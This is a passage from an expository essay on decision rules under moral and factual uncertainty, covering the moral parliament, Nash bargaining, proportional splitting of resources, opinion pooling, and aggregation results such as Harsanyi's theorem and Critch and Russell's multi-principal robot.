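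This result depends on how the theories' scales compare, and working that out is known as the problem of intertheoretic comparison. If the linguine's loss under Animal Welfare were less than 7 instead of 20, linguine would win. It would also win if Kira kept the table's losses but rescaled each theory so that its worst dish scored 0 and its best scored 1. The totals would then be 0.76 for linguine, 0.59 for curry and 0.40 for pork pie. Philosophers have not agreed on how to decide which scale is right, and some doubt that such comparisons are possible.

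Averaging is also prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. If Kira had a credence of one in a thousand in a theory on which ordering the curry meant a loss of 10,000, the curry's expected loss would rise by about 10, and she would have to order something else.

In the moral parliament, Kira's four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry because nobody objects strongly to it. Sixty delegates want to talk the others out of pork, and the Animal Welfare delegates also want to talk the others out of clams.

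However, given the losses in the table, the Human Welfare delegates would not agree to curry if dinner were the only motion. If they vote for pork pie, the Vertebrate Welfare delegates for linguine, and the other 30 for curry, they expect a lottery with an average loss of 0.9 for Human Welfare. Curry has a certain loss of 2. They would therefore agree to curry only in exchange for support on another motion, though they should ask for little because dinner matters little to them.

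If there is no other motion, the advisers' belief that a lottery will decide the vote can backfire. Pork pie would have a 40% chance in the lottery whether or not its opponents united behind one dish, so they see no need to unite. Pork pie then wins the actual count with 40 votes, against 30 each for linguine and curry.

### The case for and against the parliament

The parliament's main advantage is that a theory's power depends only on its credence. Nobody has to compare the stakes of different theories, such as a broken prohibition under one and a spoiled dinner under another. A theory with a credence of one in a thousand gets one delegate in a thousand, however high its stakes. Delegates can still show what matters most to them by conceding minor motions to win major ones.

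Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose one theory rates option A at 10 and option B at 1, a second theory rates them the other way round, and both rate option C at 5. Maximising expected choiceworthiness will never select C, because A or B always averages at least 5.5, whatever weights the theories have. But delegates who expect a lottery would not choose C either. In an evenly divided parliament, a lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each side.

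The parliament has an advantage if C scores 6 on both theories. Evenly matched delegates will then agree on C, whatever units their theories use. An agent that averages the scores also chooses C if it gives the theories equal credence and takes their scores at face value, but it chooses B if it doubles all of the second theory's scores. The parliament is more reliable here because it does not need a common unit, rather than because it favours moderate options in general.

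The most serious theoretical objection is that the parliament's preferences can be circular. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and their rankings of X, Y and Z match those of May's criteria. If the delegates vote on only two options at a time and have nothing to trade, two thirds outvote the rest each time, so the parliament prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. "My favourite option" has the same defect.

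A series of separate votes can even leave every theory worse off. Suppose each of three motions would benefit two theories by 1 and harm the third by 3, with a different theory harmed each time. All three motions pass by two to one, and every theory has a net loss of 1. The delegates could avoid this by considering the motions together, but the more decisions they combine, the harder it is to work out what they would agree on.

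Newberry and Ord reply that almost any rule that avoids fanaticism must have this drawback. They cite a trilemma that Nick Beckstead set out in 2013 for uncertainty about facts. An agent starts with a certain benefit and is offered a thousand trades in a row, each of which makes the benefit vastly larger but reduces the chance of getting it by 1%. After all the trades, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 20,000. An agent that accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer this long shot to the original certainty, which seems reckless. An agent that refuses one of the trades is timid, because it gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. An agent that accepts every trade but still prefers the original certainty has intransitive preferences.

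If the trilemma carries over to moral uncertainty, the parliament's circles count less against it, because its rivals must have some comparable fault. But that would not show that circles are the least bad of the three, and Newberry and Ord themselves suggest that timid approaches may be worth exploring.

Another objection is that the parliament's rules are still not fully specified. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can draw on expected utility theory, which is widely accepted for uncertainty about facts. Political theorists have no comparable consensus on how a parliament should work, and Newberry and Ord concede that specifying theirs fully may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. They don't say, for instance, which of several possible compromises the delegates would choose. The best-known answer in bargaining theory is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950.

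## What happens when internal advisers bargain?

Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the sides' gains. Each side's gain is how much better off it would be than if the talks failed. Suppose one agreement gives two people gains of 4 each, while another gives them 2 and 6. Both total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the solution is the even split.

Multiplying the gains also removes the need for a common scale. If we doubled one person's utilities, every product would double and the same agreement would still have the largest one. Nash proved that only this solution has this property and meets three other conditions. First, the parties never pass up a Pareto improvement, a change that is better for at least one of them and worse for none. Second, parties in identical positions do equally well. Third, removing an agreement they would not have chosen doesn't change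 their choice.

### Credence as bargaining power

An agent usually has more credence in some moral theories than in others, so their negotiators should not have equal power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, allow for this by using credences as exponents. If the agent has a credence of p in theory 1 and 1 − p in theory 2, it should choose the option that maximises

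(u₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's utilities according to the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the disagreement point, the outcome that would follow if the imaginary negotiators failed to agree. The agent can also choose a lottery between options, but it can't choose any option or lottery that has lower utility than the disagreement point according to either theory.

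This rule avoids the counting problem of "my favourite theory". Ten identical copies of utilitarianism, each with a credence of 9%, together have the same influence as one copy with a credence of 90%, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ.

The rule is less convincing when there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. The negotiators have nothing to trade, so the result is a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat. The chance would still be 90% if the stricter theory held that eating meat was as bad as murder. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which takes the stakes into account, would probably mean not eating it.

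### What if the talks fail?

When a union and an employer negotiate, both can estimate what a strike would cost them. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points, including:

- Worst outcome: each theory gets the utility of the available option it ranks lowest. These may be different options, so the disagreement point need not be anything that could happen.
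- Random dictator: a lottery selects one theory, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and the agent does what that theory ranks highest.
- Doing nothing: the agent keeps the status quo.

The choice of disagreement point can decide the result. In one example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do.

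| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Abdullah can rule out the rat experiments at once because both theories rank them below the cash transfers, but including them can still change which option wins. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and uses the worst outcomes, −50 and 0, as the disagreement point. The cash transfers then bring gains of 60 and 10, and their product of 600 beats 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes would be 10 and 0. Disease eradication would then win with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, because the cash transfers would bring no gain on the view that all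 sentient creatures count. If he instead uses a random dictator as the disagreement point, he should hold a lottery with a 78% chance of disease eradication and a 22% chance of the leaflets.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can leave out options such as a hopeless application when they work out the worst outcomes, so that these options don't change the result. That still leaves several candidates for the disagreement point, and they suggest picking one that gives satisfactory answers overall. This is reasonable, but if we choose the disagreement point for the answers it gives, we can't also use it to justify those answers.

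Using doing nothing as the disagreement point favours whoever is content with the status quo, though it may seem the most natural choice. In the project example, doing nothing means declining, which the Pessimist prefers to approving. The Pessimist therefore has no reason to accept any chance of approval and effectively has a veto. If the disagreement point were the worst outcomes or a random dictator, two equally powerful advisers would toss a coin between approving and declining.

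An extreme disagreement point can even make the outcome depend on a theory the agent hardly believes. Suppose option A scores 1 and option B scores 0 on a theory with 99% credence, and the scores are reversed on a theory with 1% credence. If the disagreement point is −100 for the 99% theory and 0 for the 1% theory, the solution is B. The negotiator for the 99% theory would lose so much if bargaining broke down that she concedes everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore claim only that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness.

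### When does a compromise win?

Bargaining is most appealing when there is a good compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options and use the worst outcomes as the disagreement point.

| Option | Utility on theory 1 | Utility on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Options A and C each leave one theory with no gain, so their products are zero. With equal credences, the product is 0.7 for B and 0.5 for a coin toss between A and C. B remains the solution as long as the agent's credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

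However, maximising expected choiceworthiness on the same 0-to-1 scales leads to the same choice. If p is the credence in theory 1, the averages for A, B and C are p, 0.7 and 1 − p, so B has the highest average over exactly the range of credences in which bargaining selects it. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer bargaining. The two rules differ only outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in theory 1, maximising expected choiceworthiness selects A, while bargaining selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

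Bargaining does not favour every compromise either. Like the delegates in the moral parliament, the negotiators reject a compromise if some lottery between the extremes is better for both. A compromise therefore has to lie above the straight line that joins the extremes on a graph of the two theories' utilities.

### One decision or two?

The most serious objection to bargaining concerns how an agent divides up its decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in common-sense morality and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. The table gives the value of each combination of choices under both theories, with the utilitarian figure first.

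| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian view, killing one is better than letting two die by 1 point, and the right donation is better by 19. On the common-sense view, letting two die is better by 19 points, and supporting the homeless is better by 1.

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the theories rank the two options in each one oppositely, so she should toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on both theories. If she treats the choices as one decision, the negotiators can trade. The utilitarian negotiator agrees that Jenny should let two die rather than kill, and in return the common-sense negotiator agrees that she should donate to reduce extinction risk. This outcome is worth 9 on both theories.

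The two cases differ only in how Jenny has framed her decision. In principle she could avoid the problem by treating all her decisions as a single choice, but nobody can plan a whole life that way. Any narrower frame seems arbitrary, and a bad one can lead to bad outcomes. With separate coin tosses, Jenny has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if the scales are fixed and the two issues are independent. On the numbers in the table, it leads to the 9, 9 combination whether she decides the two questions together or separately.

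Plant (2022) is less worried in *Wheeling and dealing*, because planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. He describes a student torn between working on AI safety and working on global poverty. If she chooses a career first and thinks about donations later, she may miss the best deal, which could be to work on one cause and give much of her money to the other. The example explains why people should sometimes use a wider frame, but it doesn't remove the dependence on framing.

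### Caution about theories but not about facts

Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, weighted by credence. On a logarithmic scale, going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 2 counts as much as going from 2 to 4. The rule therefore favours options that avoid leaving any theory with very little, even at some loss of average value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as aversion to moral risk.

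Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, and the disagreement point is 0 on both. A safe option is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, with a coin toss deciding which. A lopsided option is always worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. Both average 1.5, so they have equal expected choiceworthiness. But the safe option has an expected gain of 1.5 on each theory, so its credence-weighted product of gains is 1.5. Bargaining favours it over the lopsided option, whose product is √2, or about 1.41.

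People also dislike lopsided results when they judge compromises between groups. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to choose among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one case, a proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product. When the sum and the product pointed to different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The two conflicted in only 17% of the scenarios with randomly generated savings. The finding also concerns groups of people, who may have a claim to fair treatment, and it is much less clear that a moral theory has such a claim.

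Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly object that the bargaining rule is cautious about the wrong thing. They describe James, who is unsure whether a poverty charity or an animal charity does far more good per pound. Many people in his position want to split the money. Expected choiceworthiness generally can't support this unless each extra donation to a charity does less good than the last. If James has equal credence in the theories that favour each charity, bargaining supports an even split. But it equally supports tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner, because the expected gains are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin toss.

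The preference for lotteries also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose there are two charities, each theory assigns 1 to a different charity and 0 to the other, and the disagreement point is 0 for both theories. Giving everything to either charity has a product of 0, so the two options are tied. Independence implies that a coin toss between tied options is exactly as good as either of them, but the coin toss has a product of 0.5 and so ranks above both.

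Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory. But the violation has an odd consequence if James can't divide the money. When the coin lands on poverty, he still has the same two options and the same credences as before, so applying the rule again would mean tossing the coin again.

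In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. That version sets the theories' scales by how widely each theory's values are spread, so, like bargaining, it doesn't need an independent way to compare them. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

### Splitting resources in proportion

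Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the wish to split donations. They imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children abroad does five times as much good as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should instead give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. They note that some large philanthropists seem to follow a similar policy with billions of dollars.

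Proportional splitting doesn't work for the many choices that are indivisible. Suppose someone could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. If she has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him, she cannot give that theory a tenth of the decision.

Splitting can also be disastrous, as in a case called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. The agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

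| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both shafts | 0 | 0 |

Kagan's view favours blocking A and Singer's favours blocking B. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would send debris into both and kill every animal, the worst result on either view. Blocking neither is a good compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would then survive. The values should therefore be 18 and 9 instead of 16 and 8, but the argument works with either pair.

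In another case, Procreation, the problem remains even though Jane can divide her money. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Total utilitarianism favours a fertility charity and anti-natalism favours a contraception charity. If she splits the money between them, the two donations cancel out. Both theories rank buying bed nets to protect children from malaria above this split, although neither ranks it first. Yet if each theory had a representative in charge of half the money, neither representative would unilaterally switch to bed nets. Offsetting the contraception donation would do more good by the utilitarian's standards, and the anti-natalist would reason the same way about the fertility donation.

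### A market for moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues solve this by letting the representatives make binding contracts. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. She can spend her share or make a deal with another representative, and she will accept a deal only if it improves on what would happen without one. The disagreement point is the result when each representative spends her own share on whatever her theory favours. If several deals are possible, Nash's solution selects one. It needs no exponents here, because the credences already determine the shares.

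In the choice between deworming and soup kitchens, the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her money 60 to 40. In Procreation, suppose that giving the whole fortune to fertility is worth 10 to the utilitarian and −10 to the anti-natalist, with the signs reversed for contraception. Suppose also that giving it all to bed nets is worth 3 to both. An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to each representative. Spending everything on bed nets gives each a gain of 3. The product of their gains is then 3 × 3 = 9, and no other use of the money gives a larger product.

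The representatives can still make deals if their shares are unequal. Each can move one dollar to bed nets, which protects some children without changing the balance between fertility and contraception. With 80% credence in total utilitarianism and the same values, Nash's solution gives about 56% of the fortune to fertility, 44% to bed nets and nothing to contraception.

For indivisible choices, the market works much like the moral parliament. A lottery weighted by credence selects one representative to decide, but the representatives can make contracts beforehand. In Mining Safari, an even lottery between blocking A and blocking B is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives agree to it before the lottery.

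The trolley case offers no such deal, which leaves a 10% chance of pushing George. One of Kaczmarek and colleagues finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. In their alternative, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the agent only imagines the lottery and takes the option most likely to win it. The agent would then leave George alone. But in a single choice between two options where no deal is possible, this means following the theory with more credence, however much is at stake according to the other.

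Plant suggests taking the stakes into account by trading across occasions. Suppose someone has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence in a utilitarian theory that permits it. The utilitarian representative could agree to a salad in return for more charity work later.

Like the parliament, the market gives unlikely theories little influence, however high their stakes. It also limits the influence of demanding theories. Suppose George wants to spend his savings on a car. He has some credence in Singer's view that he should give the money to save a child's life, and the rest in common-sense morality, which permits either. The common-sense representative is indifferent between the two, so Singer's representative has nothing to offer in a trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or only the share that matches his credence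 in Singer's view.

They have to stipulate this answer because Nash's formula doesn't produce it. The common-sense representative gains nothing from any deal, so the product of the representatives' gains is always zero. Greaves noted in her slides that this problem is general. The bargaining rule gives almost no guidance if the agent has even a small credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally.

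Lloyd had already developed the idea of ownership in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022). He objected that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's disagreement points penalise risk-averse theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, bargaining with a random dictator as the disagreement point gives 60% of the money to health. If the health theory is instead risk-averse, valuing a share h of the money at √h, its share falls to about half, because its negotiator accepts less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its share. When there is nothing to trade, ownership guarantees the health theory its 60%.

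Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule still has the framing problem, because Jenny's representatives can trade only if she considers her two choices together. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations now, so she should choose among them in a single decision and pick the compromise worth 9 on both theories. They also note that expected choiceworthiness has its own framing problem if it rescales each theory to fit the options at hand.

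Their proposal makes the frame less arbitrary, but the outcome still depends on what the agent can consider at one time. If Jenny learns about the donation only after she makes the first choice, she can no longer trade the two choices against each other. If she has equal credence in both theories, each separate choice is a tie. The rule would then permit her to kill one person and then support the homeless, even though both theories rank the combination of letting two die and reducing extinction risk higher.

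## What if the advisers disagree about the facts?

The Optimist and the Pessimist disagree only about how likely the project is to be sound, so they have no difference in values to bargain over. The obvious remedy is to merge their credences into one and then maximise expected utility. Statisticians call the merging step opinion pooling, and there are two main ways to do it.

### Two ways to average credences

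Linear pooling takes an ordinary weighted average. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.7, and approving is worth 25.

With geometric pooling, the agent instead raises each adviser's credence in a possibility to the power of that adviser's weight and multiplies the results. It does this for each possibility, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67 for a sound project and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22 for an unsound one. After rescaling, the credence that the project is sound is 0.75, and approving is worth 37.5.

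The result is higher than 0.7 because geometric pooling gives extra influence to credences near 0 or 1. If one adviser were certain that the project was unsound, the product for "sound" would be zero, however confident the other adviser was.

The two methods also differ in what happens when the agent learns something. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in the foundations. Both advisers think inspectors find such cracks in 30% of sound projects and 50% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence, the Optimist's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.84 and the Pessimist's from 0.5 to 0.375. The agent can pool these new credences, or pool the old ones and then apply Bayes' rule to the result.

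| Credence that the project is sound | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then learn of the crack | 0.583 | 0.643 |
| Learn of the crack first, then pool | 0.609 | 0.643 |

Approving is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.6. With linear pooling, the agent therefore declines if it pools the advisers' probabilities before updating on the evidence, and approves if it pools them afterward, although the evidence is the same. With geometric pooling, the order makes no difference. Albert Madansky introduced the requirement that the order make no difference in 1964, under the name "external Bayesianity".

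*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that this requirement, though it seems reasonable, is not compelling when the advisers start from different credences. The crack example suggests why. Before the inspection, the Optimist gave the crack a probability of 32% and the Pessimist 40%. Updating the pooled credence has the same effect as letting each adviser update and then reweighting them in proportion to those probabilities, which raises the Pessimist's weight from 0.5 to 0.56. This reweighting is sensible if the crack is also evidence about which adviser is the better judge.

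Geometric pooling has a worse problem, since it can lead the agent to approve a project that both advisers would decline. Suppose both advisers now think the project has a 0.5 chance of being sound. One puts 0.49 on a faulty design and 0.01 on faulty materials, and the other reverses these figures. Pooling the three possibilities geometrically gives √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 for each fault and 0.5 for a sound project. Rescaling raises the credence in a sound project to 0.78, so the agent approves it. Linear pooling would leave the credence at 0.5.

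*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that no formula avoids both problems unless it copies one adviser. Some statisticians have replied that a pooled credence is not any individual's belief and need not behave like one. That is a fair defence of pooling separate experts' opinions, but it doesn't help with internal advisers, because their pooled credence is supposed to guide one individual.

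Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists further considerations for both linear and geometric pooling. Linear pooling does well if we judge credences by how close they are to the truth. Geometric pooling produces credences that add up properly even if an adviser's own credences do not. An agent that pools linearly cannot fully trust each adviser individually unless it is sure they will agree.

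The choice of pooling rule should depend partly on where the advisers' credences came from. Suppose both started at 0.5, and each then saw independent evidence that raised its credence to 0.8. Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.8. But each piece of evidence favours a sound project by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, which makes the right credence 0.94. Multiplying the credences without taking roots first gives this answer. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that geometric pooling suits information the advisers share, while multiplying suits private information. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) draws on this distinction. Advisers in the same head presumably share most of their evidence, so multiplying would usually count it twice.

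### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Advisers can disagree about values and facts at once. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members disagree only about values. He assumed that the members all maximise expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The theorem also applies to an agent and its advisers, but it requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

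Combining the advisers' values in Harsanyi's way and pooling their credences separately fails in general, as Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and that it never picks an option when every member prefers another. The group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs entirely. Philippe Mongin obtained a similar impossibility result in 1995 within Savage's theory.

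Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, attribute the impossibility to the last condition, even though it looks harmless. They describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each rates killing the other at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so a duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, and both prefer it to no duel.

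Yet the average of their utilities is −2 whoever wins, so a group with those average values would not want the duel at any credence. The gentlemen agree only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite values, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

One person's internal advisers can also agree on a choice while disagreeing about the facts. Suppose someone is considering a new job. One of her advisers loves travel and is sure the job involves a great deal of it, while another hates travel and is sure the job involves none. Both favour taking the job, but one of them is badly wrong about the travel. She should therefore check with the employer instead of accepting because her advisers agree.

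Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when they agree on the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. Under this weaker condition, averaging utilities and credences separately is again possible. It is also required, since the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its credences a linear pool of the members' credences.

The part about credences is surprising, since the condition covers only choices on which the members' credences already agree. The proof starts with an event that every member gives a probability of one half. Each member is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to events that the members disagree about. The condition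 doesn't settle the weights, and by itself it even allows one member to have all the weight.

Howard Raiffa had already taken the same side in 1968. He noticed that the experts on a panel might all prefer one option even though their average utilities and average credences favoured another, and he thought the decision should follow the averages.

But linear pooling causes trouble again if the group also has to learn by Bayes' rule. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that, under some mild further conditions, a group can maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only if it combines values linearly and credences geometrically. Such a group can approve the project with the two possible faults even though every member would decline it.

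Agreement on probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the weaker condition can force a group to act against what all its members would want if they pooled their private information. Suppose the two advisers who reached 0.8 on independent evidence are considering a project that gains 10 if it is sound and loses 90 if it isn't. Each would decline, because approval breaks even at 0.9. The condition requires the agent to use 0.8 too, and so to decline, even though the advisers' combined evidence supports 0.94, which is high enough to approve.

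### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Another approach keeps each adviser's beliefs and values together and lets the advisers' influence change as the agent learns. Critch and Russell (2017) developed this approach in *Servant of Many Masters* for a machine that acts on behalf of several people.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. By their own estimates, each can then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before they see the cake.

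A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is lower, Bob gets it all. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but Critch and Russell show that the robot still can't give both of them 27.

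They prove that a plan is Pareto optimal, judged by each person's own beliefs, only if the weights change with the evidence. After some observations, the weight of person j must be proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations, given the robot's actions),

where wⱼ is the person's starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that this person gave to what the robot has seen. At each step, the robot estimates how good an action is for each person using that person's own beliefs, and maximises the weighted sum.

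Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so she gets it all.

If everyone has the same beliefs, they all give the observations the same probability, so the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's. If everyone has the same values, the rule reduces to pooling the credences linearly and then learning from the evidence. This learning is why the Pessimist's weight rose to 0.56 after the inspector found the crack.

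Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated agent on a grid. The agent served two people, called principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each move cut the second principal's weight, relative to the first's, by a fifth. After eight moves, that relative weight was 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

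Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each stage. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A party in that position may want to back out, so the arrangement needs a way to hold people to a bet they have lost.

Such bets may not be an improvement at all. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) argues that a plan everyone prefers is a real improvement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The cake plan fails this test because Alice should prefer it to half a cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if that chance is below one third. The duel fails for the same reason.

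When the advisers are internal, the rule oddly gives those that predict well more influence over the agent's values as well as its beliefs. That makes sense between Alice and Bob, who have separate interests and can freely stake them on a bet. But if the part of a person that cares mostly about money predicts the weather better than the part that cares mostly about friendship, that is hardly a reason for the person to care more about money.

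### Caution, and a game between Optimism and Pessimism

The agent could also treat every credence from the Pessimist's 0.5 to the Optimist's 0.9 as reasonable, and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule, known as maximin expected utility, its standard form in 1989. Approving the project is worth −25 at worst, so an agent following this rule declines.

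In this case the rule uses the Pessimist's credence, but it doesn't always favour the same adviser. If someone offered the agent a bet that paid out when the project was unsound, the worst credence would be the Optimist's 0.9. The agent would then use 0.5 for one decision and 0.9 for the other, which no agent with a single pooled credence would do.

The opposite rule judges every option by its most favourable credence, so approving is worth 75. An agent can also mix the two rules by giving the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. Approving is then worth 75 − 100α, and the agent approves if α is below 0.75.

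Experiments suggest that neither constant caution nor constant hope describes people well. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) discusses an urn that contains balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a known 50% chance of $10 to a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is one of five named colours. But many prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10% chance. Maximin can't explain the second choice if the person regards all the colours alike. Her worst-case probabilities for the ten colours are then equal and can't add up to more than 1, so none can exceed 10%.

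Chandrasekher and colleagues model such a person as two selves who play a game over her beliefs. The game starts from a collection of sets of credences. Optimism picks one of the sets, trying to make the option look as good as possible. Pessimism then picks a credence from that set, trying to make it look as bad as possible. The value of the option is its expected utility at the credence that Pessimism picks:

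value = max over the sets, of the min over the credences in the chosen set, of expected utility.

The model becomes maximin if there is only one set, because Optimism then has no choice to make. If every set contains only one credence, Pessimism has no choice, and each option is judged by its best case.

Suppose Optimism can choose between two ranges of credence that the project is sound, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.64 to 0.9. To evaluate approval, Optimism picks the second range and Pessimism then picks 0.64 from it, so approving is worth 10. The agent would likewise pay 64 for a ticket that pays 100 if the project is sound. It would pay only 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if the project is unsound, because Optimism picks the first range and Pessimism then picks 0.7. The two tickets together guarantee 100, but the agent's separate values for them add up to only 94, which is a sign of caution about the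 unknown.

If the ranges are instead 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.9, which don't overlap, the tickets are worth 70 and 40, or 110 in all, so the agent is attracted to the unknown. In general, the more Optimism's sets have in common, the more power Pessimism has. The model can reproduce both choices about the urn if every two of the sets must overlap but larger groups of them need not.

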